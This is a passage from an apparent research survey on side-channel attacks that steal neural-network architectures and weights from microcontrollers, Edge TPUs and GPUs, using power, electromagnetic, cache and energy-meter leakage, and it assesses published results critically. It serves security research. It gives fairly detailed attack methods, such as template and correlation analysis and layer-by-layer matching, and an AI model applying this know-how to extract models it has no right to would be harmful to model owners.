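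The first of these is a side-channel tool of the kind that security laboratories use to test encryption products. The convolutional network stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, so each weight had only 256 possible values, but the signal was weak. The attacker needed about 10,000 or 50,000 traces to distinguish the correct weight, depending on which stored result they analysed.

On MNIST, the copy correctly classified one fewer image per 10,000 than the original. The average error in its weights was 0.0025, which is also the average error from rounding numbers to the nearest 0.01. This would be expected if the search had found the nearest candidate for almost every weight. But Batina and colleagues do not report how often the attack recovered an individual weight correctly or how often the copy and the original gave the same answer, and neither can be inferred from their nearly equal accuracy.

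### Did the attack work on the 32-bit chip?

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) state that extracting parameters from the 32-bit chip "is not successful". They give no reason in their comparison of earlier attacks, and the statement conflicts with the published results. Besides the three networks, Batina and colleagues report recovering a single weight of 2.453 on the Cortex-M3, using about twice as many traces as on the 8-bit chip.

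The evidence for the complete networks is less convincing, however. Joud and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper demonstrates its weight-recovery method mainly on the 8-bit chip and does not explain how to adapt it to the 32-bit chip, which can handle all the bits of a product together and so leave the attacker without a separate signal for each byte. The paper also does not explain in detail how to go from one weight to a whole network, and the code is not available.

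The paper also never mentions recovering biases, as Joud et al. and Kurian et al. both note. An attacker who does not know a neuron's bias cannot calculate the neuron's output, so it is unclear how the copies could have been so accurate unless the biases were zero or came from somewhere else.

Batina now seems to take a more modest view of the results. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which she co-wrote, lists CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a small number of weights from the early layers of small models. Kurian and colleagues' statement is too sweeping, since the attack did recover a weight on the 32-bit chip. But the claim that it recovered whole networks on that chip depends on accuracy figures that outsiders cannot check.

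### Signs, biases and accumulated errors

Joud and colleagues studied the steps that the 2019 paper had skipped. Their chip, a Cortex-M7, has dedicated hardware for floating-point arithmetic and is powerful enough to run practical image classifiers. They gave their attacker more help, including the architecture and a second device for learning when each operation takes place. They also wrote the target programs themselves. Unlike attackers who work from a network's outputs, theirs did not need to see any.

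Their search started with a rough estimate, then tested values at smaller and smaller intervals around the best candidates. For a neuron with four inputs, they recovered each weight with an error below 0.0000004, far more precise than the 0.01 of the earlier experiment. They then recovered all 64 weights of a network with five hidden layers to within 0.00001. But they had made up this network for the test, and it had only positive weights, no biases and no useful function.

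A weight in the middle of a neuron's sum is harder to recover than a weight in an isolated multiplication, because the chip adds each product to a running total that the attacker has to predict. A mistake in the first weight therefore makes the predictions for the second less accurate. If the attacker calculates the neuron's output incorrectly, the error carries over to every neuron in the next layer.

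Signs are also hard to recover here, but for a different reason than in the attacks on outputs. The inputs to a hidden layer in a ReLU network are never negative, so a product always has the same sign as its weight. Changing the weight's sign changes the same bit in every trace, and correlation ignores a constant difference. Joud and colleagues instead looked at whether the running total grew or shrank when the chip added the next product, which shows whether two weights have the same sign. In simulations with little noise, this method gave the correct sign for 91.6% of weights, but only 78.8% of neurons had all their signs right.

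Biases were the hardest to recover. A neuron adds its bias to the total without multiplying it by an input, and if the total is much larger than the bias, rounding removes most of the information about the bias. In another simulation, the attack recovered 96.8% of weights but only 35.8% of biases to within 0.001, counting only values whose sign it got right. Joud and colleagues left this problem to future work and did not claim they could recover a complete trained network.

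Other researchers have recovered biases more successfully by using timing. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an attack by Maji and colleagues that recovered weights and biases from small networks on microcontrollers, with errors below 1% for floating-point values. However, the attacker had to know the architecture, and the researchers switched off the chip's other functions to make the traces easier to read.

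### Recovering one weight exactly

In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of a weight from the power consumption of a Cortex-M4. They used a template attack, in which the attacker first learns how a device's signal depends on its data and then uses that knowledge to interpret the target's traces.

The attacker needs a device of the same type as the target that they can program with any weights. Fillo and colleagues recorded 50,000 traces from 500 random networks on such a device. Since they knew the weight and input for each trace, they sorted the traces by the number of ones in the binary product and calculated a typical signal, or template, for each count. Only 16 of the 33 possible counts (0 to 32) occurred often enough for this, so they estimated the other templates from the trend.

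They then scored each candidate weight $\hat w$ by how well it explained the target's traces:

$$L(\hat w) = \sum_i \log p\big(\mathbf{t}_i \mid c_i(\hat w)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the signal measured for input $i$, $c_i(\hat w)$ is the number of ones the product would contain if the weight were $\hat w$, and $p$ is the probability of that signal according to the template. As with correlation analysis, the attacker predicts the number of ones for each guess. But correlation analysis only looks for a linear relation, while here the attacker has measured beforehand what signal to expect and how much it varies.

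Fillo and colleagues targeted the first weight of the first layer in a small four-layer network. They set it to 1.43, which the chip stores as roughly 1.42999995, the nearest 32-bit floating-point value. They ran the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 traces. The attack recovered the exact value 99% of the time with 171 traces, and every time with 263 or more.

The ambiguity from the toy example appeared here too. After a rough first search, the six best candidates were the correct weight, its negative, and a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it. In one run, the attack needed seven traces to rule out the 1,024 nearest 32-bit numbers, the closest of which differ from the weight by about 0.0000001. But a value 256 times too small ranked above the correct weight until the attack had used 446 traces. That run was harder than average, but it shows that 263 traces will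 not always be enough.

The results come from a single weight with a single value. The attacker knew the architecture and which multiplication to look for, and could choose the input. Fillo and colleagues made the templates and carried out the attack on the same physical board, reprogramming it in between. A real attacker would usually need templates made on one board to work on another, but the researchers leave testing this to future work.

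It is also uncertain how well the attack would work on a chip like the one Joud and colleagues used. The Cortex-M4 has floating-point hardware, but the target program did its multiplications in software. Software multiplication takes many more instructions, and the signal revealed information about the product at several points during the calculation. Weights in later layers would be harder to recover, because the attacker must recover the earlier weights before calculating the inputs to those layers.

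## Recovering the architecture of models on commercial accelerators

Microcontrollers do their multiplications one after another, which is why Batina and colleagues could pick out single neurons in the signal. Many products instead run their networks on an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once, which makes single weights much harder to isolate. Even counting the layers is harder on parallel hardware, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). But how long each layer keeps the chip busy, and in what pattern, still depends on the layer's type and size. An attacker can use this to recover the architecture without learning any weights.

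In December 2024, Kurian and colleagues published TPUXtract, an attack that recovers the architecture of models running on Google's Edge TPU. Google uses this accelerator in its Pixel devices and its Coral line of small computers, but does not publish the chip's internal design.

### Too many combinations to train on

Many earlier attacks on architecture relied on a trained predictor, similar to a kennen metamodel but with physical signals as input instead of the model's answers. Kurian and colleagues argue that an attacker could never produce enough training examples to cover the designs a real target might have.

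They count 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer. A convolutional layer has 432, which combine the number of filters, the kernel size, the activation function, the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the padding at the image's edges. Pooling layers have 48, and so do depthwise convolutions, a variant of convolution that needs less computation. A fully connected layer has 5,000, since it can have 1 to 1,000 neurons and any of five activation functions.

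A layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues show two small networks with identical pooling layers. The preceding convolutional layer has 8 filters in the first network and 32 in the second, so the second network's pooling layer processes four times as much data and gives off a very different signal. A classifier with a separate class for each case would need 5,528 classes for a network's first layer and about 30 million for its second, one for each pair of first and second layers. If no class matches the target's design, the classifier's answer will be wrong.

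### One layer at a time

TPUXtract avoids this by making its reference signals during the attack. The chip works through a network's layers in order, so the beginning of the trace depends only on the first layer. The attacker runs every option for that layer on the same kind of chip, records each one, and finds the recording that best matches the beginning of the target's trace. The attacker then builds two-layer networks that all start with the recovered first layer and differ only in the second, so the new recordings include the first layer's effect on the second. The attacker continues layer by layer until the whole trace is matched.

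The attacker measures similarity with the Pearson correlation, as in the attacks on weights, but records the signal for each guess instead of predicting it with a leakage model, so the attack works on a chip whose internal design is secret.

Suppose a network has 10 layers, with 100 options for each. There are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible networks, but an attacker who can identify each layer before moving to the next needs only $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ comparisons. MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, has 28 layers. With 5,528 options for each, there are about $10^{105}$ possible networks, but the attacker needs only about 155,000 comparisons.

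That is still a lot of recordings. TPUXtract takes about three hours per layer, nearly all of it to make reference signals. The last column of the table shows this time multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy (%) | Approximate time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 100 | 3.5 |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 99.67 | 8 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75 | 100 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 99.4 | 9 |
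| Inception V3 | 95 | 100 | 12 |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 100 | 30 |

### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 ready-made models for the chip. Some classify images, while others find objects, outline them or track a person's pose. TPUXtract made no mistakes on 14 of the models, and its average accuracy was 99.91%. They calculated accuracy from the edit distance $L(s', s)$, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered description $s'$ into the true one $s$:

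$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{L(s', s)}{|s|}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the true description. MobileNet V2 has 308 hyperparameters. TPUXtract got one of them wrong, giving a fully connected layer 963 neurons instead of 965, so the error is 1/308, or about 0.3%. In a standard MobileNet V2 this is the last layer and has one neuron for each class, so an attacker who could see the full list of class probabilities would have known the right number.

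The score leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, by adding them or joining them end to end. The trace shows when a layer does this, but not where its second input comes from. When the inputs were added, Kurian and colleagues could identify the source by setting the weights of candidate layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal. This requires tampering with the target, and they did not show how an attacker would do it. The method also failed when the layer joined its inputs end to end. For the tests, they assumed the attacker had guessed all these connections correctly. That may be reasonable for a well-known design like ResNet-50, whose connections follow a regular pattern, but less so for a private one.

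The published list of options also seems incomplete. It has kernel sizes from 2 to 7, but ResNet-50, Inception V3 and the MobileNets all use many kernels of size 1. Kurian and colleagues say that an attacker can add options to the list, and they presumably did so themselves, since they could not have achieved perfect scores otherwise. In that case, their searches covered more than 5,528 options per layer.

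The paper does not report recreating a working model or a close surrogate, and it names the lack of parameter extraction as a limitation. An attacker with only the architecture would still have to train the network or find the weights in some other way. However, the researchers' university, NC State, reported in *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", and quoted Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, as saying that they had recreated the working model or a very close surrogate.

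The announcement also said that the attacker needs no knowledge of the software behind the AI, whereas the paper assumes that the attacker knows which software runs the model. The paper also makes stronger assumptions, namely that the attacker can hold a probe to the chip while the target runs, send inputs of known size, and run thousands of other models on the same hardware. NC State says the attacker needs a second device with the same specifications. Someone who has bought a product containing an Edge TPU might manage all this, but a customer who only sends queries over the internet could not. The attacker does not need to see the target's outputs or know about its training data. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Google.

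### Reading a graphics processor's power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered architectures from graphics processors, which run much larger networks than a microcontroller can. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside the processor's power cable. A graphics processor splits each step of a network, such as a convolution or a ReLU, among many cores, and all of them must finish before the next step begins. The current drops briefly while cores wait, leaving a visible gap in the signal between steps. The signal during each step depends on the type and size of the operation but not on the values being processed, so a single recording is enough.

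Their attack does use trained predictors. One network labels each moment of the recording with a type of step, and others estimate each layer's hyperparameters. The estimates may contradict one another, so the last stage looks for the closest set of whole numbers that describes a possible network:

$$\min_{x} \sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the first estimate of hyperparameter $i$ and $x_i$ is its corrected value. The corrected values must obey rules such as

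$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2p - k}{q} \right\rfloor + 1$$

which gives the width of a standard convolution's output from its input width $s_{\text{in}}$, padding $p$, kernel size $k$ and stride $q$. With an input 32 pixels wide, a padding of 1, a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 1, the output must also be 32 pixels wide. If those values are right, an estimate of 31 has to be wrong.

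Maia and colleagues trained the predictors on 500 networks and tested them on 64 others. The predictors labelled 96.8% of moments correctly and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 networks. Convolutions raise the overall accuracy because they are easy to recognise and take so long that they account for about three-quarters of the moments. The predictors recognised only 51% of the moments spent on sigmoid functions and 56% of those spent on tanh. Average accuracy for the hyperparameters of convolutional layers was 96% to 97%.

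These and similar results show that the objection to trained predictors is too broad. A predictor needs millions of classes only if it treats every combination of layers as a separate case. Maia and colleagues instead estimated sizes as numbers and used the rules above to make neighbouring layers agree, so their method could recover networks it had never seen. But it still has trouble with features that were not in its training data. For example, Kurian and colleagues point out that it cannot identify ReLU6, a variant of ReLU that is common on phones. TPUXtract can also identify only the options on a list, but adding an option takes one more recording per layer and no retraining.

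Maia and colleagues' attack requires a graphics processor similar to the target's. When they left one older processor out of the training data, accuracy on it fell to 61.3%, although it stayed above 93% for two processors that had closely related ones in the data. The target must also process a large batch of images at once, typically 64 to 96 for ImageNet networks, because a single image uses too little of the processor to give a clear signal. The method does not handle networks with complicated branches.

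It also cannot detect dropout, which operates only during training, because the hardware shows only the operations a trained network performs. Kennen-o, by contrast, usually detected dropout from a digit classifier's outputs alone, since a network's outputs can also contain traces of its training.

### From across the room

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a graphics processor's radio emissions, which travel much further than the magnetic field around its power cable. These emissions vary in strength as the processor reads and writes its memory, and the pattern of memory use depends on the network's architecture. A distant signal is noisy, so the attacker needs many training examples. To save effort, Xiao and colleagues first trained their predictor on memory activity logs from 2,300 networks, which a computer can collect automatically, then adapted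 it using radio recordings of only 260 networks. This raised the accuracy of its layer labels from 92.5% to 97.6%.

The ModelSpy attack was tested on 260 unseen networks and five consumer graphics processors. Its labelling accuracy was 97.6% with the receiver one metre away, and it got 94.0% of hyperparameters right. On one of the processors, labelling accuracy was still about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. The attack also worked through walls of wood, glass and concrete. Labelling accuracy averaged only 70.5% when the attacker had trained the predictor on a different generation of processor.

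As in the power-cable attack, the percentage of correctly labelled moments overstates the accuracy of the recovered architectures. The average edit distance was 14% of the length of the true sequence, or about one correction for every seven steps. For ResNet-101, a network with about 100 layers, it was 20%. Yet when Xiao and colleagues trained the recovered version of ResNet-101 on the original's training data, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within one percentage point of the original's. Similar accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the exact architecture.

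### Software on the same processor

Other attackers need no physical access to the machine and only run a program on it. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) did this in *Cache Telepathy* on ordinary processors, where a network's convolutional and fully connected layers are usually computed as matrix multiplications. The software library that multiplies the matrices splits each one into blocks that fit in the cache. A hostile program that shares the cache can detect when the library starts on a new block, count the blocks and work out the size of the matrix.

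An attacker can then calculate the hyperparameters from the size of the matrix. For a convolutional layer, the weight matrix has one row per filter and $D \times R^2$ columns, where $D$ is the number of input channels and $R$ is the kernel size. If the matrix has 128 rows and 576 columns and the input has 64 channels, the layer has 128 filters and $R^2 = 576/64 = 9$, so the kernels are 3 by 3.

Yan and colleagues measured their attack's success by how many candidate architectures remained. VGG-16, an image classifier, has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer. With 32 possible filter counts and 11 kernel sizes for each, there are $352^5$, or about $5.4 \times 10^{12}$, combinations, which the attack reduced to 16. For ResNet-50, it reduced more than $6 \times 10^{46}$ candidates to 512. Yan and colleagues estimated that training all 512 to find the best one would cost about $74,000.

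Those results are for one open-source library. With Intel's library, the attack left 6,144 candidates for ResNet-50 if the attacker's program shared memory with the target's. Most cloud providers prevent such sharing, so the attack without it may be more realistic. Without shared memory, $5.7 \times 10^{15}$ candidates remained for ResNet-50, far too many to try, so the attack largely failed on that model. Under the same conditions, it left 1,936 candidates for VGG-16.

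Cache Telepathy also found some of ResNet-50's branches. Adding an earlier output to a layer's output lengthens the pause before the next multiplication, and the two outputs must be the same size. From these pauses and sizes, the attack could find where a connection began and ended in some parts of the network, but not where the matrices were small and the pauses short. Yan and colleagues recovered some of these connections four years before TPUXtract, which Kurian and colleagues describe as the first attack on networks with branches.

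*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used the energy meter built into Intel and AMD processors. Operating systems had already stopped ordinary programs from reading the meter because earlier researchers had shown it could leak secrets. But programs inside Docker containers, the isolated packages many cloud customers use to run their software, could still read it. The meter's readings are too infrequent to show clear boundaries between layers, so Gao and colleagues trained a network to find them.

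They estimated the number of filters in a convolutional layer from the energy it used, which is roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic it does. That amount depends on all the layer's hyperparameters, so an attacker who has worked out the others can calculate the number of filters.

Gao and colleagues trained DeepTheft on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% accurate by edit distance, and the hyperparameters scored 99.60% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. The attack needed only one recording per target. The training networks came from popular model families, so these scores may not hold for a target with an unusual design. Docker's security team acknowledged the problem and planned a fix for September 2023. Closing off the meter does not remove the risk entirely, because Gao and colleagues had similar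 success using changes in the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary programs could read without special permission.

### The accelerator's own settings

Some accelerators run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange. The owner chooses how many calculations the circuit does in parallel and how many bits it uses for each number. An attacker who wants the weights usually has to know these settings first, and most published attacks assume the attacker does. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recovered both settings from the power use of a digit classifier, using a sensor circuit on the same chip. Circuits that do more calculations in parallel repeat their pattern of activity faster, which makes them easier to tell apart.

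A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified the settings with more than 95% accuracy from a single trace, and without error from the average of four traces. However, there were only eight possible combinations, from four degrees of parallelism and two levels of precision. Lomet and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already knew the network. In TPUXtract, by contrast, the attacker knows the type of chip but not the network.

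### Language models

There is less published evidence on language models. Xiao and colleagues tested variants of BERT, an early language model, and the average edit distance for these was about 9%. They also found repeating patterns in signals from Llama but did not report recovering its architecture. Large language models often run on several graphics processors at once, each with its own signal, and they left this case to future work.

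Researchers who study side channels in locally run language models have often been more interested in recovering the text than the architecture. Many of these models are public, so their architecture is already known, but users' conversations with them are private. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the cache to infer a user's prompts and the model's replies. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes extracting both from physical signals.

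## Recovering weights from graphics processors

An attacker can recover a network's architecture from a graphics processor because each layer keeps the whole chip busy in a characteristic way. Weights are harder to recover because each one affects only one small step in a calculation that the chip spreads over hundreds or thousands of threads. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used a physical attack to recover weights from the graphics processors of two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers use to run networks inside robots and other devices. They knew of no earlier physical attack that had recovered weights from a graphics processor. A conference version of the paper followed in 2025.

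### Many threads and an unsteady clock

Unlike a microcontroller, a graphics processor divides its multiplications among threads, which it runs in groups of 32 called warps. The Jetson Nano has 128 cores and the Orin Nano has 1,024. A probe picks up signals from many cores at once, along with activity from the rest of the chip. The hardware also schedules warps at run time, and its clock is unstable, so the same multiplication happens at a slightly different moment in each trace. The attacker has to align the traces before comparing them. Each clock cycle is also much shorter, because the two processors ran at 920 and 625 MHz, while the microcontrollers that Batina and Joud attacked ran at 20 to 100 MHz.

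In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how well parallel work hides a weight. They built a circuit on an FPGA in which several units multiply the same input by different 8-bit weights, and varied the number of units. They then tried to recover the weights through correlation analysis of the whole chip's power use. With 100,000 traces, the attack failed once eight units ran in parallel, because some wrong guesses matched the signal better than any correct one. In a simulation without noise, it failed at about 15 units. They concluded that an attacker would need a probe close enough to pick up only a few units.

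That limit may not carry over to graphics processors. In the FPGA circuit, every unit receives the same input, so the other units' signals also depend on the input the attacker knows, and averaging more traces does not remove them. Many threads on a graphics processor work on different parts of an image, so their signals behave more like random noise. This may be why BarraCUDA succeeded with a probe beside power-supply components instead of directly over the cores, although it needed up to 20 million traces.

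A neural network also contains far more secret values than a cipher. An AES encryption key can be as short as 16 bytes, while EfficientNet-B0, the image classifier that Horvath and colleagues attacked, has about five million weights.

### Attacking a sum one step at a time

A 3 by 3 kernel on a grey image multiplies nine weights by nine pixels and adds the results. Horvath and colleagues searched 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, a range with about 35,000 possible values for each weight. An attacker who could predict only the final total would have to guess all nine weights together, from about $8 \times 10^{40}$ combinations.

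The processor cannot compute the total in one step, however. It builds up a series of partial sums:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th input, $w_j$ is its weight and $s_j$ is the running total after $j$ steps. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total only has to find $w_j$, and can then calculate $s_j$ and move on to the next weight. Nine searches of 35,000 candidates come to about 315,000 guesses.

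Each new total overwrites the old one in a register, a small store inside the processor, and the signal depends on how many bits change. Suppose the total is 5 (0101 in binary) and the next input is 2. A weight of 1 makes the total 7 (0111), which changes one bit. A weight of 3 makes it 11 (1011), which changes three bits. The attacker uses correlation analysis to choose between the candidate weights, as on a microcontroller.

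The order of the additions depends on Nvidia's software, whose source code is not public, so Horvath and colleagues had to work it out from the compiled program. With 16-bit weights, each partial sum included one new weight. With 8-bit weights, the processor used an instruction that adds up to four products at once. An attacker may then have to guess four weights together, which gives $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. 8-bit weights can therefore be harder to recover than 16-bit weights, even though each has only 256 possible values.

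### What the attacker needs

Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knows the architecture, perhaps from an attack like that of Maia and colleagues. They also assumed that the attacker can open the device, remove its heatsink and record its emissions while it processes known inputs. For most 8-bit layers, the attacker must also be able to choose the inputs.

The attacker needs a second, identical device to find out when each weight affects the signal. Horvath and colleagues recorded one set of traces with a weight held constant and another in which it changed at random, keeping everything else the same. They compared the two sets at every moment using Welch's t-test:

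$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_2/n_2}}$$

where $m$ is the average signal in a set, $v$ its variance and $n$ the number of traces. They took a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of leakage. In one example, 30,000 traces were enough to locate the moment when the chip handled the first weight. The test detects that the signal depends on a weight but does not give the weight's value, which can take millions of traces to recover.

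### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main results are for a modified EfficientNet-B0 processing one image at a time.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Convolutional layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
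| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

These counts do not measure how often the attack recovered a weight correctly. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, later simulated the 16-bit attack. Their simulation recovered exactly 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second, which they describe as consistent with BarraCUDA's results. They gave the attack the true values of all earlier weights, so errors could not build up. The simulated layers have only 1,152 weights in total, so these percentages may not hold for the 9,564 parameters in the table.

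BarraCUDA's target network had random weights, so the experiment shows that an attacker can recover weights from the early layers of a realistic architecture, but not that the attack works on a trained classifier.

On the Jetson Nano, biases produced a much clearer signal than weights, although Joud and colleagues had found biases the hardest parameters to recover from a microcontroller. EfficientNet's convolutional layers normally have no biases, so Horvath and colleagues added some to test this and recovered one with 5 million traces. On the Orin Nano, the biases were 32-bit numbers, and the researchers lacked the computing power to search for them.

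They also stopped after the first layer on the Orin Nano, because each partial sum in the second layer depends on four weights. An attacker can avoid guessing all four together by setting three of the inputs to zero, so that only one weight affects the sum. Horvath and colleagues did this on a separate network with a single fully connected layer, whose inputs they controlled directly. Recovering a weight took about 300,000 traces on average, and the same traces could be used for all 512 neurons because every neuron receives the same inputs. In a deeper layer, the inputs come from the layer before. ReLU turns many of them into zeros, which would help, but the researchers left open whether an attacker could produce zeros in the right places in practice.

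Processing more images at once gave little protection. When the Orin Nano handled 16 images together, the number of threads in the first layer rose from 512 to 7,232, but 500,000 traces were still enough. The processor can execute only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the extra threads wait and add little noise.

### From one weight to a whole network

Qaiss and colleagues studied a small classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs with about 550,000 weights. At six minutes per weight, searching for them one after another would take 3.3 million minutes, or a little over six years. A network with five million weights would take 57 years.

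An attacker can run much of this work in parallel. The kernels in a layer do not depend on one another, so separate computers can search for their weights at the same time. Within a kernel, though, each search needs the result of the one before, and each layer needs the results of all earlier layers. The classifier with 550,000 weights has no more than 128 kernels or neurons in any layer, and its longest chain of dependent searches covers about 5,100 weights. With 128 graphics processors, the search could in principle finish in about three weeks if every search found the correct weight.

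In a 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated that attacking a network with five million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000. At the talk's rate of five minutes per weight, that is 12 to 14 cents per hour of processor time. In the paper they say that they lack the computing resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. They expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first two, but did not attack any.

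### Modelling a whole group of threads

BarraCUDA attacked programs that run on the processor's general-purpose cores. Newer graphics processors also have Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single operation and do much of the computation in large networks, including language models. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack on Tensor Cores, tested on a Jetson Orin Nano.

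Tensor Cores do more calculations in parallel, which makes any one of them harder to pick out. BarraCUDA had predicted the bit changes caused by a single thread and treated everything else as noise. But the threads in a warp often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. In Kraken's test network, one operation used each weight with 16 different inputs, so the attacker could predict the combined effect:

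$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}\big(s^{\,i}_{\text{old}},\, s^{\,i}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{HD}$ is the Hamming distance between the old and new totals for input $i$. This model accounts for more of the signal. If the 16 contributions were equal and independent, and the background noise were strong, the correlation for the correct weight would be about four times as high. The number of traces needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about one-sixteenth as many.

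The measured gain over BarraCUDA is less clear. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with millions for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA needed millions mainly for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, the type Kraken attacked, its average was also about 300,000. Kraken faced a harder target, with Tensor Cores and a 920 MHz clock instead of 625 MHz, so needing the same number of traces would still be an improvement.

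A further gain came from combining moments. As a kernel slides across an image, the processor uses the same weight many times with different inputs, and a single trace records several of these uses. For two moments $x$ and $y$, Horvath and colleagues added the two predictions together and combined the measured signals $t_x$ and $t_y$ into

$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

before calculating the correlation. Combining three moments put the correct value of one weight at the top of the list after about 10,000 traces. The same idea should work on other kinds of chip, because it relies on the network reusing its weights and not on how a graphics processor is built.

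The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network. They chose inputs in which three of every four values were zero, so that they could find each 8-bit weight separately. They expected guessing four weights together to take more traces. They did not report recovering the second layer.

### What leaked at a distance

*Kraken* also describes an exploratory experiment on a much larger target, an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, and then 100 cm away with glass in between. They call this the far field, where a signal travels as a radio wave. A common formula for where that region begins is

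$$R = \frac{2D^2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the size of the source and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of about 12 cm, the far field begins only about 1 cm away. The researchers caution that parts other than the chip may be radiating, in which case the boundary would be somewhere else.

Xiao and colleagues had already recovered architectures from several metres away using emissions linked to memory activity. Horvath and colleagues also found that the memory's signal was stronger, but they measured a weaker signal at the processor's clock frequency, which they thought was more likely to depend on individual weights.

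Each token (a word or part of a word) the model generated produced a distinct block in the signal, so the researchers could count the tokens by eye. They then used the t-test to compare fixed and random values, and found that the signal also depended on the model's inputs and on single weights in its first layer. Each weight test used 300,000 traces. Like the tests in BarraCUDA, these tests detected leakage but did not recover any values.

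The attempt to recover weight values was much narrower. The first layer of Llama has three matrices, called query, key and value, which transform the numbers representing each token. On this card, each result that a Tensor Core stores depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. With 2 million traces recorded from 100 cm away through glass, the correct value ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key and twelfth for the value.

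A random ranking would put the correct value in the top twelve only about once in 400 attempts, so the signal clearly contained information about the weights. But an attacker who picked the top candidate each time would have got only one of the three values right, even when given the seven neighbouring weights. Nobody recovered a layer or the whole model at this distance.

Without the other seven weights, the search is far larger. The stored result is

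$$s = w_8 x_8 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i x_i$$

If the attacker could keep the second part constant while varying $x_8$, that part would be a single unknown 32-bit number. The attacker would then have to test up to about $2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations for each weight, which the researchers consider feasible with enough computing power. However, a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker who controls only the text cannot vary one number and hold the others constant. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to interfere with the chip, for example with a laser, or target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They did neither, and describe the practical use of the distant attack as limited.

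### Small additions to open models

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, far too many to recover at anything like these rates. Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need them all. Many developers start from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and adapt it to their own task by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

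$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. In a typical small setup, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, for a total of 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. At six minutes per weight, searching for them one after another would take about four and a half months instead of 48 years. The small matrices are also the part that the developer paid to train and wants to keep secret.

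The open model would also give the attacker the architecture and the weights that LoRA leaves unchanged. Without it, the attacker would have to recover those weights before calculating the inputs to later layers. The researchers add that the argument applies equally to an attacker with a probe beside the chip, where their method works far better than at a distance.

The saving depends on whether the developer keeps $BA$ separate from $W$. Some developers add $BA$ to $W$ before release so the model runs faster. The chip then handles only the merged matrix, in which almost any of the 4.2 million numbers may differ from the public version. *Kraken* tests neither case, because the language-model weights it targeted belonged to Llama itself, not to a LoRA addition.

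## Testing whether a whole network can be recovered from power measurements

Horvath and colleagues expected BarraCUDA to need no more traces for deep layers than for the first two, but they did not attack any deep layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss and colleagues tested this by simulating an attack on every layer of several trained networks.

Deeper networks were much harder to recover, even from noise-free measurements. But a copy with some wrong weights can work as well as the original, and making one takes far fewer traces than recovering every weight exactly.

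### An attacker with perfect measurements

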